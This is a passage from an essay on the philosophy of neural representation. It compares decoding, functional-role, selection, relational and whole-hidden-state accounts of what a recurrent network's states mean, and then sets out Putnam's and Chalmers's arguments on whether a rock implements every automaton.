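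Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue in *What does it mean to represent?* that a history of selection is not enough to make something a representation. Evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along, but they do not seem to represent food, and it would be odd to say that they had misrepresented something else as food. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a system represents something only if it can detect its own mistakes. For example, a person who mistakes a rope for a snake can discover the error when the rope does not move or bite.

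They also built a small circuit that meets this condition. A unit for "salt" keeps itself active through a self-connection, much like the one-unit memory, but error units inhibit it if the substance turns out not to taste salty. The plain one-unit memory and the coin machine have no such check, so by this standard neither represents anything. The condition identifies an important ability, but it is too strict for explaining the flip-flop networks, where a wrong stored bit explains a wrong output whether or not the network can detect the error.

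### A state's place among the others

On the fourth account, a state gets its meaning from its relations to the network's other states. Lehky and Sereno proposed a similar idea, "intrinsic coding", in their commentary on Brette. They compared the responses of many neurons with one another rather than with an outside stimulus.

Relations among states don't always determine what each state means, because the relations can be symmetrical. In the one-unit memory, swapping −0.96 and +0.96 leaves the relation between them unchanged. Three such memories side by side have eight stable states at the corners of a cube. Reordering the units and flipping their signs gives 48 ways to map the cube onto itself, and each preserves how the states change over time without input. The relations therefore fit 48 different assignments of the three bits equally well.

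A constant bias could put a unit's resting values at different distances from zero, so an observer could tell them apart. But this asymmetry would not determine what the values mean, because reversing the input and output wires would still swap the pulses they stand for.

Brette objects that these relations hold among the neurons, but only an observer notices them. Shea's version of the idea partly answers this objection by requiring that the system use the relations. In the rat hippocampus, for example, relations among place cells can correspond to relations among places, and the rat can use that correspondence to find its way.

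The four accounts give different answers about whether the meaning changes. The table assumes that training produced the memory's weights in both versions:

| A state means | Both wires of the memory reversed | Coin machine moved to Panama |
|---|---|---|
| What an observer can decode | Changes | Changes once most coins are balboas |
| What the rest of the system does with it | Changes | Stays the same |
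| What training or selection favoured it for | Changes | Changes if accepting balboas has become its function |
| Its place among the other states | Stays the same | Stays the same |

### The complete hidden state

Much of the dependence on context disappears if an observer considers the whole hidden state. A network's past affects its next update only through its present hidden state. If the weights stay fixed, the present state and the later inputs determine every later state and output. Each complete state therefore has a single functional role within the network, which is to map every possible sequence of later inputs to a sequence of outputs.

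Part of a state can be ambiguous even when the complete state is not. In the code that stores a in one unit and ab in another, the complete state (−1, +1) always means that b is −1, although neither unit alone shows this. In the sentiment network, the running total shows how the next word will count only when combined with the modifier state.

A change of input also no longer counts as a change in a state's meaning. The one-unit memory at −0.5 can end up negative or positive, depending on the input. Both outcomes are part of the role of −0.5, just as "it dissolves in water but not in oil" describes one substance. Likewise, when one change in the hidden state raises one output and lowers another, both effects are part of the same role, because the role includes all the outputs.

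The argument works only if the state is complete. In an LSTM, the state must include the memory cells as well as the visible activities. In a looped language model, it must include which block of layers comes next, because different blocks can treat the same numbers differently. In a chatbot, it must include the earlier text that the model can still use. A direction whose effect reverses during a conversation is only part of that state, so the reversal doesn't show that one complete state has two roles. In a noisy network, a state's role specifies the probabilities of outputs rather than definite outputs.

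Several states can also share one role. In the hundred-unit memory, two hidden states with the same average k lead to the same outputs for all later inputs, even if every unit's activity differs between them. A state's role therefore determines how the network will respond to later inputs, but not the exact activity of its units.

Even when a network's complete state is known, its meaning still depends on the weights. The complete state of the one-unit memory can be an activity of +0.96 both before and after the weights on its wires change sign, but that state has a different role in each version. Learning also changes weights, so it can change a state's role in the same way.

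The meaning of a state also depends on the world outside the network. Suppose the memory receives its input from a smoke detector that sends +1 for smoke and −1 for no smoke, and is right 90% of the time whether or not there is smoke. If there is smoke on half of the occasions, a stored +1 means a 90% chance of smoke. If there is smoke on only 1% of them, the chance is about 8%, because false alarms greatly outnumber real ones. The weights, the hidden state and the pulse are the same in both cases. If the input came from a door sensor instead, the same state would not indicate smoke at all.

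### Why the parts still matter

Treating every complete state as a unit of meaning has a drawback, which Shea discusses using the task in which monkeys judged the colour or motion of dots. In a simplified version, the system has three parts, which represent the rule, the colour evidence and the motion evidence. Each part has two possible values, so the system has eight complete states, four leading to each response.

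Shea prefers to give each of the system's three parts its own content. One part represents which feature will earn a reward, another whether most dots are red or green, and the third whether most are moving left or right. A list of the eight complete states and their responses would also be correct, but it would not show how the system solves the task. The advantage of interpreting each part separately grows quickly with the number of parts, since 20 two-valued parts have more than a million complete states.

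Shea also considers whether the colour part stops representing colour when the rule makes motion relevant. Its meaning would then change with context, but Shea rejects this idea because it overlooks what the same activity does under the other rule. In Shea's view, the activity means "mostly red" under both rules, and the rule determines whether it affects the choice.

Even then, the activity could represent either that most of the dots are red or that the middle of the screen is mostly red, since both would explain the monkey's success equally well. Shea accepts this ambiguity as the right result. The analysis also assumes the mechanism that Mante and colleagues proposed. If the rule instead changes the inputs to prefrontal cortex, as other models of the same recordings allow, the activity may not divide into the same parts.

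### Whether any state could mean anything

All these accounts assume that some ways of assigning meanings to states are better than others. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if the mapping could be chosen freely, any ordinary object would count as carrying out any computation. A practical version of this problem arises in interpretability experiments, where unrestricted maps can fit an algorithm to an untrained network.

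Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the steps:

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its surroundings constantly affect it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Call its states during the seven successive minutes s1 to s7.
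3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
4. Define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6".

The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same trick seems to turn a rock into a one-bit memory. Suppose the pulses are 0, +1, 0, 0, −1, 0. If we label the rock's states at steps 2 to 4 "+1" and those at steps 5 and 6 "−1", the labels match the correct outputs.

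Chalmers replied that this mapping describes only what happened on one occasion. To carry out a computation, a system has to make the right transition whenever it is in a given state, however it got there. It also has to be able to make the transitions that did not occur on that run. With three possible inputs at each of six steps, there are 729 sequences, and the labels on the rock are wrong for nearly all of them. If the pulse at step 5 had been 0, the memory would have stayed at +1, but nothing would have made the rock enter a state with that label.

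Chalmers showed that the reply needs more than this. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. One dial setting can stand for the automaton's actual run, and other settings for runs from other starting states. Each tick of the clock can then be labelled as the next state in the run. Under this labelling, the object would reliably make the right transitions, including those that did not occur on the actual run. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

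Chalmers's solution was to use automata with inputs and with states made up of several components, like the entries in a hidden state. Each component has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the automaton specifies. *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes Chalmers's remark that finite automata of this kind are no more powerful than ordinary ones. They are useful because they constrain the physical system much more tightly.

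In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same series of states as a given program does on a given input. This is compatible with Chalmers's point that the mapping describes only what happened on one run. The dispute is about whether transitions that never happen can matter. They clearly matter when interpreting a network, because the claim that a unit stores a bit is partly a prediction about what would happen after a different pulse or a knockout.

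Causal structure therefore rules out the rock, but how far it determines what a network's states mean depends on how much of the network the description includes. If the one-unit memory receives no input, swapping the labels "+1" and "−1" leaves every transition correct. Once the description includes the input wire, only one labelling assigns "+1" to the state that a +1 pulse produces.

Requiring a separate part for each variable settles other cases. If unit 1 stores a and unit 2 stores b, then b has its own unit and ab does not. But this requirement would also rule out a mixed code, in which each bit is stored along a direction across both units. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests a better test, which distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that a system's operations respond to. The hundred-unit memory can vary in 100 dimensions, but its recurrent weights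 and output respond only to k. In a mixed code for two bits, the input wires can also help identify the directions, because a pulse that flips a moves the state along one direction and a pulse that flips b moves it along another.

None of this distinguishes the coin machine in the United States from the same machine in Panama, because its parts affect one another the same way in both countries. To explain the difference, the description must include the coins that usually cause Q and the reasons people keep the machine.
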